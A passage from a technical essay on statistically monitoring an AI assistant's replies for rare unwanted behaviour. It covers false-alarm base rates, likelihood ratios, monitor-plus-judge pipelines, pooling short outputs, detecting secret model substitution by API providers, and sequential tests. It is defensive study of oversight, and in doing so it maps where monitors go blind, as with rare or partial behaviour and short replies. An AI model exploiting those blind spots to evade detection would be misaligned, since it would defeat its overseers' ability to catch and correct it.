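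If a detector catches every attack and raises one false alarm per 100,000 normal events, about 66% of its alarms are correct. Catching only 70% of attacks lowers that share only to 58%. But with one false alarm per 1,000 normal events, only about 2% of alarms are correct even if it catches every attack, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates between ten and 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to the target.

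The assistant's unwanted behaviour is 50 times as common as the attacks Axelsson considered, so its monitor can have a false-positive rate 50 times as high and still have the same share of correct alarms. Even if the monitor catches every instance of the behaviour, that rate is only 0.05%.

How many false alarms people will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but inferred from studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants that most operators would lose all faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. The target of 50% correct alarms may therefore be too low if the assistant's alarms go straight to people.

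Axelsson also raised what he called the unit of analysis problem of how much data a detector should examine before it raises an alarm or counts as having missed an attack. He treated ten log records as one event. Judging each record separately at the same false-alarm rate would have produced ten times as many false alarms. The assistant's developer has a similar choice between judging single replies and whole conversations.

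### What a forensic expert reports

In forensic text comparison, an expert compares a disputed text with texts that a suspect is known to have written, and reports only the likelihood ratio. The judge or jury supplies the prior odds, the other input to Bayes' rule, from the rest of the evidence. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes this division of roles for authorship verification.

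*Strength of Linguistic Text Evidence* (Ishihara, 2017) gives two reasons why an expert should not state the final odds. The expert doesn't know what the court believes about the other evidence, so cannot calculate them. Stating them would also amount to an opinion on guilt, which is not the expert's role. The Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales are among the bodies that support the likelihood-ratio approach, according to *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026).

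Ishihara measured how the strength of authorship evidence depends on text length, using chat messages by 115 people who had been caught in undercover police operations in the United States. The system combined word sequences, character sequences, and style features such as punctuation and vocabulary richness. Ishihara tested it on 39 comparisons between samples by the same author and 1,482 comparisons between samples by different authors.

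| Tokens in each sample | Equal error rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.42 |
| 1,500 | 5% | 0.15 |
| 2,500 | 2% | 0.20 |

The cost measures the quality of the likelihood ratios. It is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for one that provides no information, and it heavily penalises ratios that strongly favour the wrong conclusion. It rose at 2,500 tokens, even though the system made fewer errors, because a few pairs of texts by different authors received ratios that strongly favoured a single author. But in a companion experiment, *Strength of forensic text comparison evidence from stylometric features*, where Ishihara used style features alone, the misleading ratios became weaker with more text, and accuracy rose from about 76% at 500 words to 94% at 2,500.

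Some of the ratios were too large to believe. The best version of the combined system, which used samples of up to 2,500 tokens, gave one same-author pair a ratio of more than 10²², stronger than DNA evidence. Ishihara attributed this to the small database, which contained almost no examples of such extreme scores. He then applied a method that limits ratios to what the data can support, and the highest ratio it allowed was about 28. As with the 3/n rule, data from a few dozen authors cannot show that a coincidence has a one-in-a-billion chance.

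Ishihara then worked out what a ratio of 28 would mean to a court. If the two hypotheses were beforehand equally likely, the probability that the suspect wrote the text would be 96.6%. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, which are almost exactly the assistant's, it would be 2.7%.

### Likelihood ratios from very short texts

Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, tested text-message samples as short as 100 tokens. Their method, LambdaG, replaces topical words with grammatical labels, calculates how probable each token is under a model of the suspect's grammar and under models of other people's, and adds up the logarithms of the ratios. They compared three ways of converting this total into a usable likelihood ratio. With 100 tokens of known writing, two had error scores above 0.9 and the third scored above 1, which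 is worse than reporting nothing. All three worked well when both the disputed and the known writing had at least 200 tokens.

The conversion is necessary because the raw totals greatly overstate the evidence. A total of 4 means 10,000 to 1, but many were between 50 and 100, and one exceeded 3,300. Barlow and colleagues think repetition is the cause. They cite Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife in writing and used even more semicolons than she did. LambdaG would count every semicolon as new evidence that she was the author. One of their corrections divides the total by the square root of the number of tokens. Another multiplies it by the share of tokens that occur only once in the text.

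A developer who puts a style score into Bayes' rule has to do the same kind of check. In a test with equal numbers of unwanted and normal replies, the replies with a likelihood ratio near 10 should include about ten unwanted ones for every normal one.

Reporting a ratio for each reply also shows which alarms to check first. In the simulated case at 298 tokens with 1% false positives, a reply that barely reaches the threshold has a ratio of about 10, so the probability that it is unwanted is 1%. A typical unwanted reply has a ratio of about 150, which gives a probability of 13%.

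A company that sells a monitor to many developers can publish likelihood ratios for replies of each length, but it doesn't know how common the behaviour is in each customer's traffic. A developer that builds its own monitor has to supply both the likelihood ratios and an estimate of how common the behaviour is.

### Sending alarms to a second check

An alarm can trigger a slower, more accurate check instead of settling the question by itself. Janga and Zhan advise against basing any decision about a person on a short-text detector alone. In computer security, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes rules for when to respond.

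Suppose the developer sends every reply that the style monitor flags to a judge model, which reads the reply together with the customer's question. The judge catches 90% of unwanted replies and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, though both rates are invented for this example.

1. The style monitor reads a million 50-token replies and flags 216 unwanted and 49,950 normal ones.
2. The judge reads these 50,166 replies. It confirms 194 of the unwanted ones and wrongly confirms about 500 of the normal ones.
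3. People review the remaining 694 replies, of which 28% are unwanted. At a minute each, this takes under 12 hours of work a day.

In the odds form, the two likelihood ratios multiply, so the odds are 1/999 × 4.3 × 90, or about 0.39, which is a probability of 28%. If the judge read all million replies instead, it would catch 900 unwanted ones, but it would do 20 times as much work and only 8% of its alarms would be correct.

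The judge can't recover unwanted replies that the first check missed, which in this example is 784 of the 1,000. The first threshold should therefore be looser than it would be for a monitor working alone. In the simulated case at 50 tokens, a threshold that flags 5% of normal replies catches 36% of unwanted ones, and one that flags 20% catches 68%. After the judge, the looser threshold would leave 608 true alarms a day instead of 328, but 23% of alarms would be correct instead of 40%, and the judge would have to read four times as many replies.

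### When both checks make the same mistakes

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two checks err independently. Suppose some customers write chattily and the assistant replies in the same style. The wording of those replies may cause the style monitor to flag them wrongly and the judge to make the same error.

The judge's overall false-positive rate of 1% doesn't rule this out. At that rate, the judge would wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 normal replies if it read them all. If all of those were among the 49,950 that the style monitor wrongly flags, the judge would wrongly flag 20% of the normal replies it receives.

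| Share of the monitor's false alarms that the judge confirms | True alarms left | False alarms left | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 194 | 500 | 28% |
| 5% | 194 | 2,498 | 7% |
| 20% (greatest possible overlap) | 194 | 9,990 | 2% |

Checks that draw on similar evidence overlap in practice. Ghatpande and colleagues compared Japanese blog posts of about 1,000 characters, using five sets of style features and two learned embeddings. They combined the scores with a logistic regression, which allows for the overlap. The best pair of style-feature sets had a loss of 0.443 (lower is better), and using all five lowered it only to 0.441. Adding a different kind of evidence helped more, as the best mixture of features and embeddings had a loss of 0.325, compared with 0.388 for the best single system, an embedding.

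Two AI judges may also overlap. When Desai and colleagues asked several models to explain their verdicts on whether a text was AI-written, the explanations mostly cited the same evidence and interpreted it the same way. So a second judge that reads only the reply may add little to the first. The customer's question, the rest of the conversation or the model's internal activity would give the second check information the style monitor hasn't used.

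The developer can measure the overlap by testing the judge on replies that the style monitor has flagged, rather than on random ones. Of 500 flagged replies, about 498 would be normal. The judge should wrongly confirm about five of these if its mistakes are independent of the monitor's, and about 100 in the worst case. Only about two replies would be unwanted, far too few to estimate what share of unwanted replies the judge catches.

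## Can many brief responses be judged together?

A monitor that can't judge one 50-token reply may still be able to judge 200 of them as one sample. Eder (2010), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested whether many short pieces can replace one long text. Eder built each 8,192-word sample from chunks drawn at random from a single work. Chunk length varied between samples, doubling from two words (4,096 chunks per sample) up to 4,096 words (two chunks per sample). Eder then used Burrows's Delta to attribute each sample to an author.

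Chunk size made little difference in any language or genre. Samples with two long chunks did slightly worse than samples with many short ones, perhaps because many short chunks cover more parts of a book. About 218 of the assistant's replies would total 8,192 words.

Eder cut the chunks from longer works and warned that complete short texts might behave differently. Epigrams and sonnets, for example, compress their content and use more verbs and fewer adjectives. The developer should therefore compare pools of complete replies with reference pools that also contain complete replies.

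The minimum-length formula also supports pooling. In the simulated case, the 298 tokens it requires are about six of the assistant's replies.

### What pooling assumes

All the chunks in one of Eder's samples had the same author. The calculation for six replies likewise assumes that all six show the behaviour. If only some do, the normal replies dilute the evidence.

Each reply must also add new information. If the assistant sends 200 customers the same paragraph about returns, the 200 copies contain no more evidence of style than one copy. Replies from one conversation are rarely identical, but they share a customer, a subject and often some phrases, so their scores tend to be high or low together.

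The correction resembles the one for dependent tokens. Suppose N replies come from conversations of m replies each, and the scores of two replies from the same conversation have a correlation of r. The effective sample size is then

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 100 conversations of ten replies and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 replies count as 1,000/2.8, or about 357.

A correlation r between all the replies in a pool is more serious, because it limits the effective sample size to 1/r. If r is only 0.01, a million replies count as fewer than 100 independent ones. This could happen if a new promotion slightly changed the wording of a whole day's replies. The developer could not detect the problem from the spread of scores within that day, and would have to measure how much the average score varies between normal days.

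Resampling whole groups avoids having to estimate r. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to estimate how often different reviewers' comments on the same scientific paper were similar. The researchers drew 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, kept every pair of comments from each, and calculated the rate. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the confidence interval from the spread of the results. The assistant's developer could resample whole conversations or whole days in the same way.

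### Detecting a changed model from short outputs

Several systems pool short outputs to find out whether a commercial model has changed. Many of them send the model their own fixed prompts, so a change in what customers ask can't affect the result. Stability Monitor, the system that Leshin and colleagues built, works as follows:

1. Send a fixed set of prompts, each several times, for a total of 800 requests. Convert every answer into an embedding. Together the embeddings form a "fingerprint" of the model.
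2. For each prompt, measure the distance between the new answers and those in a baseline fingerprint, and add up the distances.
3. Shuffle the old and new answers to each prompt at random and calculate the total again. Repeat this many times. The share of shuffles with a total at least as large as the real one is the p-value, which is small when chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.
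4. Combine the p-values from successive fingerprints, and report a change when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold.

Leshin and colleagues tested the method on changes of model family, model version, serving software, numerical precision and temperature. It detected four of the five changes at the next fingerprint. The fifth, a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect.

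On live services, some of the changes it reports may not matter to users. In December 2025 it flagged a provider that had only switched hardware after a machine failed. In November, nearly every fingerprint of one provider's version of the model Kimi K2 was flagged as a change, while the version hosted by the model's developer was never flagged.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used countable features instead of embeddings. They compared collections of AI-written reviews, news stories and tweets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which covers the whole distribution of a feature. For word count, the test finds the length at which the two collections differ most in their share of shorter texts. If 40% of the texts in one collection and 30% in the other have under 50 words, the gap at 50 words is 10 percentage points.

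To measure sensitivity, researchers mixed texts from an older OpenAI model and its successor into two collections, one with a slightly larger share of the successor's texts. With 11,000 texts in each collection, word count revealed a difference of 3 percentage points in 97% of comparisons. With 22,000, it revealed a difference of 2 points in 84% of comparisons. No feature revealed a difference of 1 point.

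Word count worked well partly because the successor's texts averaged about 284 tokens and the older model's about 107. If an assistant writes replies of similar length in two different states, which may happen, the developer would need a different feature. But testing many features raises the risk of a false alarm. With 11 independent features and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 43%. Dima and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With this correction, they could use all the features and detect differences of 4 points with 11,000 texts and 3 points with 22,000, without knowing in advance which feature would work.

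Dima and colleagues also showed that a shift that is hard to see in single texts can be clear when many are pooled. They had Llama 3 write 3,000 book reviews with normal instructions and 3,000 with an added line that called it the darkest and saddest model ever and told it to ignore that description. The average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42, a shift of about 0.29 standard deviations. The test detected this easily, although the sample reviews they print look much alike.

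Carefully chosen prompts can greatly reduce the number of responses needed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always gives the same first token, but on these prompts it varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. Their method, B3IT, sends five such prompts three times each and compares the 15 single-token answers with 50 earlier answers per prompt.

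On nine small open models that the researchers had altered in various ways, B3IT had an AUROC of 0.90. The next-best method that used only the models' outputs reached 0.61 at the same cost. B3IT scored 0.87 even when the alteration was a single training step on one example. In 23 days of monitoring 53 commercial services, it found eight lasting changes, and one provider's public record confirmed that the provider had replaced one model with another.

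Fifteen tokens can be enough here because the prompts make the separation very large. But the result doesn't show whether the new model behaves worse. Short probes would also miss a behaviour that appears only in long conversations, such as the drift that Ding and colleagues studied.

### When a provider swaps some of the replies

A change may affect only some replies. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with a deliberate version of this problem, in which a provider secretly answers a tenth of requests with a cheaper model. The auditor has a copy of the model that the provider claims to be using, and proceeds as follows:

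1. Measure how surprising each reply is to the claimed model, compared with what that model would normally produce.
2. Find the temperature setting at which the average surprise across all the replies is closest to zero. This removes differences that affect every reply, such as an honest provider's choice of temperature.
3. Count the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
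4. Compare the count with the highest that honest settings would normally produce. In one test with 200 replies of at most 30 tokens, the limit was seven.

With 200 requests, about 20 of which went to the substitute, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting with short replies, the method caught it 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% with 400. In another, with longer replies, the detection rate never exceeded 7%.

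Comparing the whole pool worked less well. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ranks each reply among many of the genuine model's replies to the same prompt, then checks whether the ranks are evenly spread. *API-TAIL* adapted this test to tolerate the same range of honest settings, and the adapted version caught none of the 10% substitutions with 200 short replies. Zhu and colleagues designed the test for auditors who know the settings, so the comparison shows how not knowing them weakens it.

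### Why the number of affected replies matters so much

Suppose every reply shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, and the developer knows the normal average precisely and wants a 1% false positive rate and 80% power. The developer then needs ((2.33 + 0.84)/0.2)², or about 250, replies. If the developer has to estimate the normal average from an equally large sample, each sample needs about 500.

If only a tenth of the replies shift, the average of the pool moves a tenth as far as it would if they all did. The number of replies needed is inversely proportional to the square of that movement, so it becomes 100 times as large. The last column of the table uses the simulated case from earlier, where the averages of normal and unwanted 50-token replies are about 1.3 standard deviations apart.

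| Share of replies affected | Replies needed, shift of 0.2 | Replies needed, shift of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 250 | 6 |
| 1 in 10 | about 25,000 | about 600 |
| 1 in 100 | about 2.5 million | about 60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 250 million | about 6 million |

For the assistant's behaviour, which affects one reply in 1,000, a shift of 0.2 would take about 250 days to detect at a million replies a day. This estimate is optimistic, because the normal average would have to stay constant to within a few ten-thousandths of a standard deviation for eight months, and any change in customers' questions could easily move it by more.

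Counting replies with extreme scores can avoid much of this dilution if the behaviour raises the scores of affected replies enough. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is affected and scores four standard deviations above normal. Detecting the change in the average score would take about 630,000 replies. However, only 0.135% of normal replies score more than three standard deviations above normal, and the affected replies raise the overall share to 0.219%. Detecting that increase takes about 22,000 replies, or roughly half an hour of the assistant's traffic.

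Counting is a poor choice for weak shifts. If a tenth of replies shift by 0.2 standard deviations, counting those more than three standard deviations above the mean would take about 950,000 replies, compared with 25,000 for averaging. A developer who doesn't know which kind of change to expect can run both tests, with a stricter significance threshold for each.

Testing smaller pools of replies can also help. Suppose one reply in 100 shifts by 0.2, but all the affected replies concern a single subject that makes up 2% of traffic. Half of the replies on that subject are then affected, and a test would need about 1,000 of the subject's replies to detect the change. The assistant would produce that many in about 50,000 replies overall, whereas a test on all traffic would need 2.5 million. If the developer doesn't know which subject to check and tests 50 of them with a Bonferroni correction,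 the total rises from 50,000 to about 96,000.

### Checking every day without too many false alarms

A monitor has to keep testing, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. If the developer tests each day's replies with a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 97%. Adding each day's replies to a growing pool and retesting it doesn't solve the problem, because the average still fluctuates by chance and, with enough checks, will eventually cross any fixed significance threshold. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when people can keep checking and stop whenever they like.

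Sequential tests based on e-values keep their guarantee however often someone checks the results. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares it to the winnings from betting that something has changed, at odds that are fair if nothing has.

The likelihood ratio is the simplest e-value, as *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) notes. In the two-coin example, a gambler starts with 1 unit, and each toss multiplies the gambler's money by 1.2 or 0.8, as before. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 100 units is then at most 1%, even if the game never ends.

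With the 60% coin, the money tends to grow and reaches 100 units after about 230 tosses on average. The earlier fixed-sample test needed about 250 tosses and still failed to detect the bias one time in five. The sequential test always detects it eventually, although some runs take far longer than average.

A change that comes late takes longer to detect. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the gambler typically has about a billionth of a unit left. If someone then swaps in the 60% coin, winning back the losses takes roughly another 1,000 tosses. To reduce this delay, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, place a fresh bet of 1 unit at every step and add up the money from all the bets. With a threshold of 365 and one observation a day, this method guarantees that the average time to a false alarm is at least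 a year, but it no longer limits the chance of ever having one.

The monitor can also change its betting strategy between replies. If recent replies seem to contain more exclamation marks, it can start betting on exclamation marks, as long as it chooses each bet before seeing the next reply. An ordinary test would lose its guarantee if the developer chose the feature after looking at the data. Zhou and colleagues found that, on three real collections of text and images, monitors that adapted this way detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

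The bets are fair only if the monitor knows how common exclamation marks are in normal replies. Zhou and colleagues estimate such averages from a set of normal examples. Their proof applies as that set becomes very large, but in their experiments 30 examples were enough to control false alarms. They also assume that successive observations are independent, so the developer might treat each conversation as one observation.

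Stability Monitor uses e-values to combine its fingerprints, which let it detect the small change in temperature after 18 fingerprints. But it compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline, so an unusual baseline could skew all the comparisons in the same direction.

### Estimating the share of affected replies

The developer may want to know how common the behaviour is, as well as whether it has increased. The share of replies that a monitor flags is a poor estimate because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed replies. If the true-positive rate t and the false-positive rate f are known, the developer can correct for both. A share π of affected replies produces a flagged share of p = πt + (1 − π)f, and solving for π gives

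π = (p − f)/(t − f)

Suppose the monitor has the same rates as Binoculars at 50 tokens, a true positive rate of 21.6% and a false positive rate of 5%, and it flags 5.5% of replies. The estimated share of replies with the target behaviour is then (5.5 − 5)/(21.6 − 5), or about 3%.

Dividing by t − f magnifies every error in p. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square of t − f. At 10 tokens, Binoculars catches 10.5% of AI texts, so t − f falls from 16.6 to 5.5 percentage points, and the estimate needs about nine times as many replies for the same precision. If t equalled f, every possible share would produce the same number of alarms, making the estimate impossible.

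For the assistant, even a full day's traffic is too little to estimate the share reliably. With a million independent replies and exact knowledge of both rates, the standard error would be 0.13 percentage points, more than the true share of 0.1%. A small mistake about the false-positive rate causes a larger error. If the rate is 5.1% and the developer assumes 5%, the estimated share is about 0.7%, seven times the true share.

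Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, similarly conclude from work on Pinterest content that when violations are rare, false positives distort the estimate much more than missed cases do. Their system therefore uses a risk score only to choose which items to examine, and a language model labels each item after reading it and the written policy. The system examines high-scoring items more often and gives them less weight in the estimate to compensate. This sampling method would do little for the assistant if people labelled the replies and the style monitor were as weak as Binoculars at 50 tokens. Even the best division of labelling effort between flagged and unflagged replies would then reduce the variance by less than 7%.

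No correction can help if the monitor flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in an assistant's conversations. For one set of conversations it reported none, so its results could not show how many defects there were.

### Measuring a corpus without judging each text

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much of the text in scientific peer reviews came from AI without classifying any single review. Their method has four steps:

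1. Collect human reviews from before ChatGPT's release, and have a language model write reviews of the same kind.
2. For each adjective, calculate the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contain it.
3. Use these shares to calculate how probable each new sentence is as human text, P, and as AI text, Q.
4. Find the AI share α that makes the whole collection most probable, where each sentence has a probability of (1 − α)P + αQ.

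The frequency of a single word can give an estimate of the share of AI sentences in a collection. Suppose "commendable" appears in 0.1% of human sentences and 1% of AI sentences. If it appears in 0.19% of the sentences in a new collection, the best estimate of the AI share is (0.19 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 10%. Very few sentences contain the word, but thousands of reviews together contain it often enough to measure. The full method combines the evidence from many adjectives.

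Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with known AI shares of up to 25%. Its estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for one conference and 2.4 for another. The best alternative, which used a classifier on individual texts, had errors of 6.2 and 11.2 points. They estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in real reviews written after ChatGPT's release, depending on the conference. They found no significant increase at the Nature family of journals.

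This method also depends on how much the two kinds of text differ. If P and Q are equal for every sentence, every value of α fits equally well. The remaining error limits the method to fairly common behaviours. For reviews from before ChatGPT, when the true share was presumably about zero, the estimates were still between 1.6% and 2.4%. That error is about 20 times the share of the assistant's replies that are unwanted, so the method could detect that the behaviour had spread to a tenth of replies, but not measure it at one in 1,000.

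### Single replies and single events

Pooling can't show which replies were affected. A significant shift in the average of 25,000 replies could come from a small change in all of them or a large change in a few. The developer would have to examine individual replies to find out, and detecting a shift in the average doesn't make a 50-token reply any easier to judge.

Pooling replies can at least give a better estimate of the base rate. If the pool shows that a tenth of replies are now affected, rather than one in 1,000, an alarm on an individual reply is far more likely to be correct.

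A single reply barely changes a pooled score. If one reply in a million gives a customer dangerous advice, it moves the day's average by a millionth of the difference between its score and a normal reply's. A monitor has to judge each reply separately to catch it.
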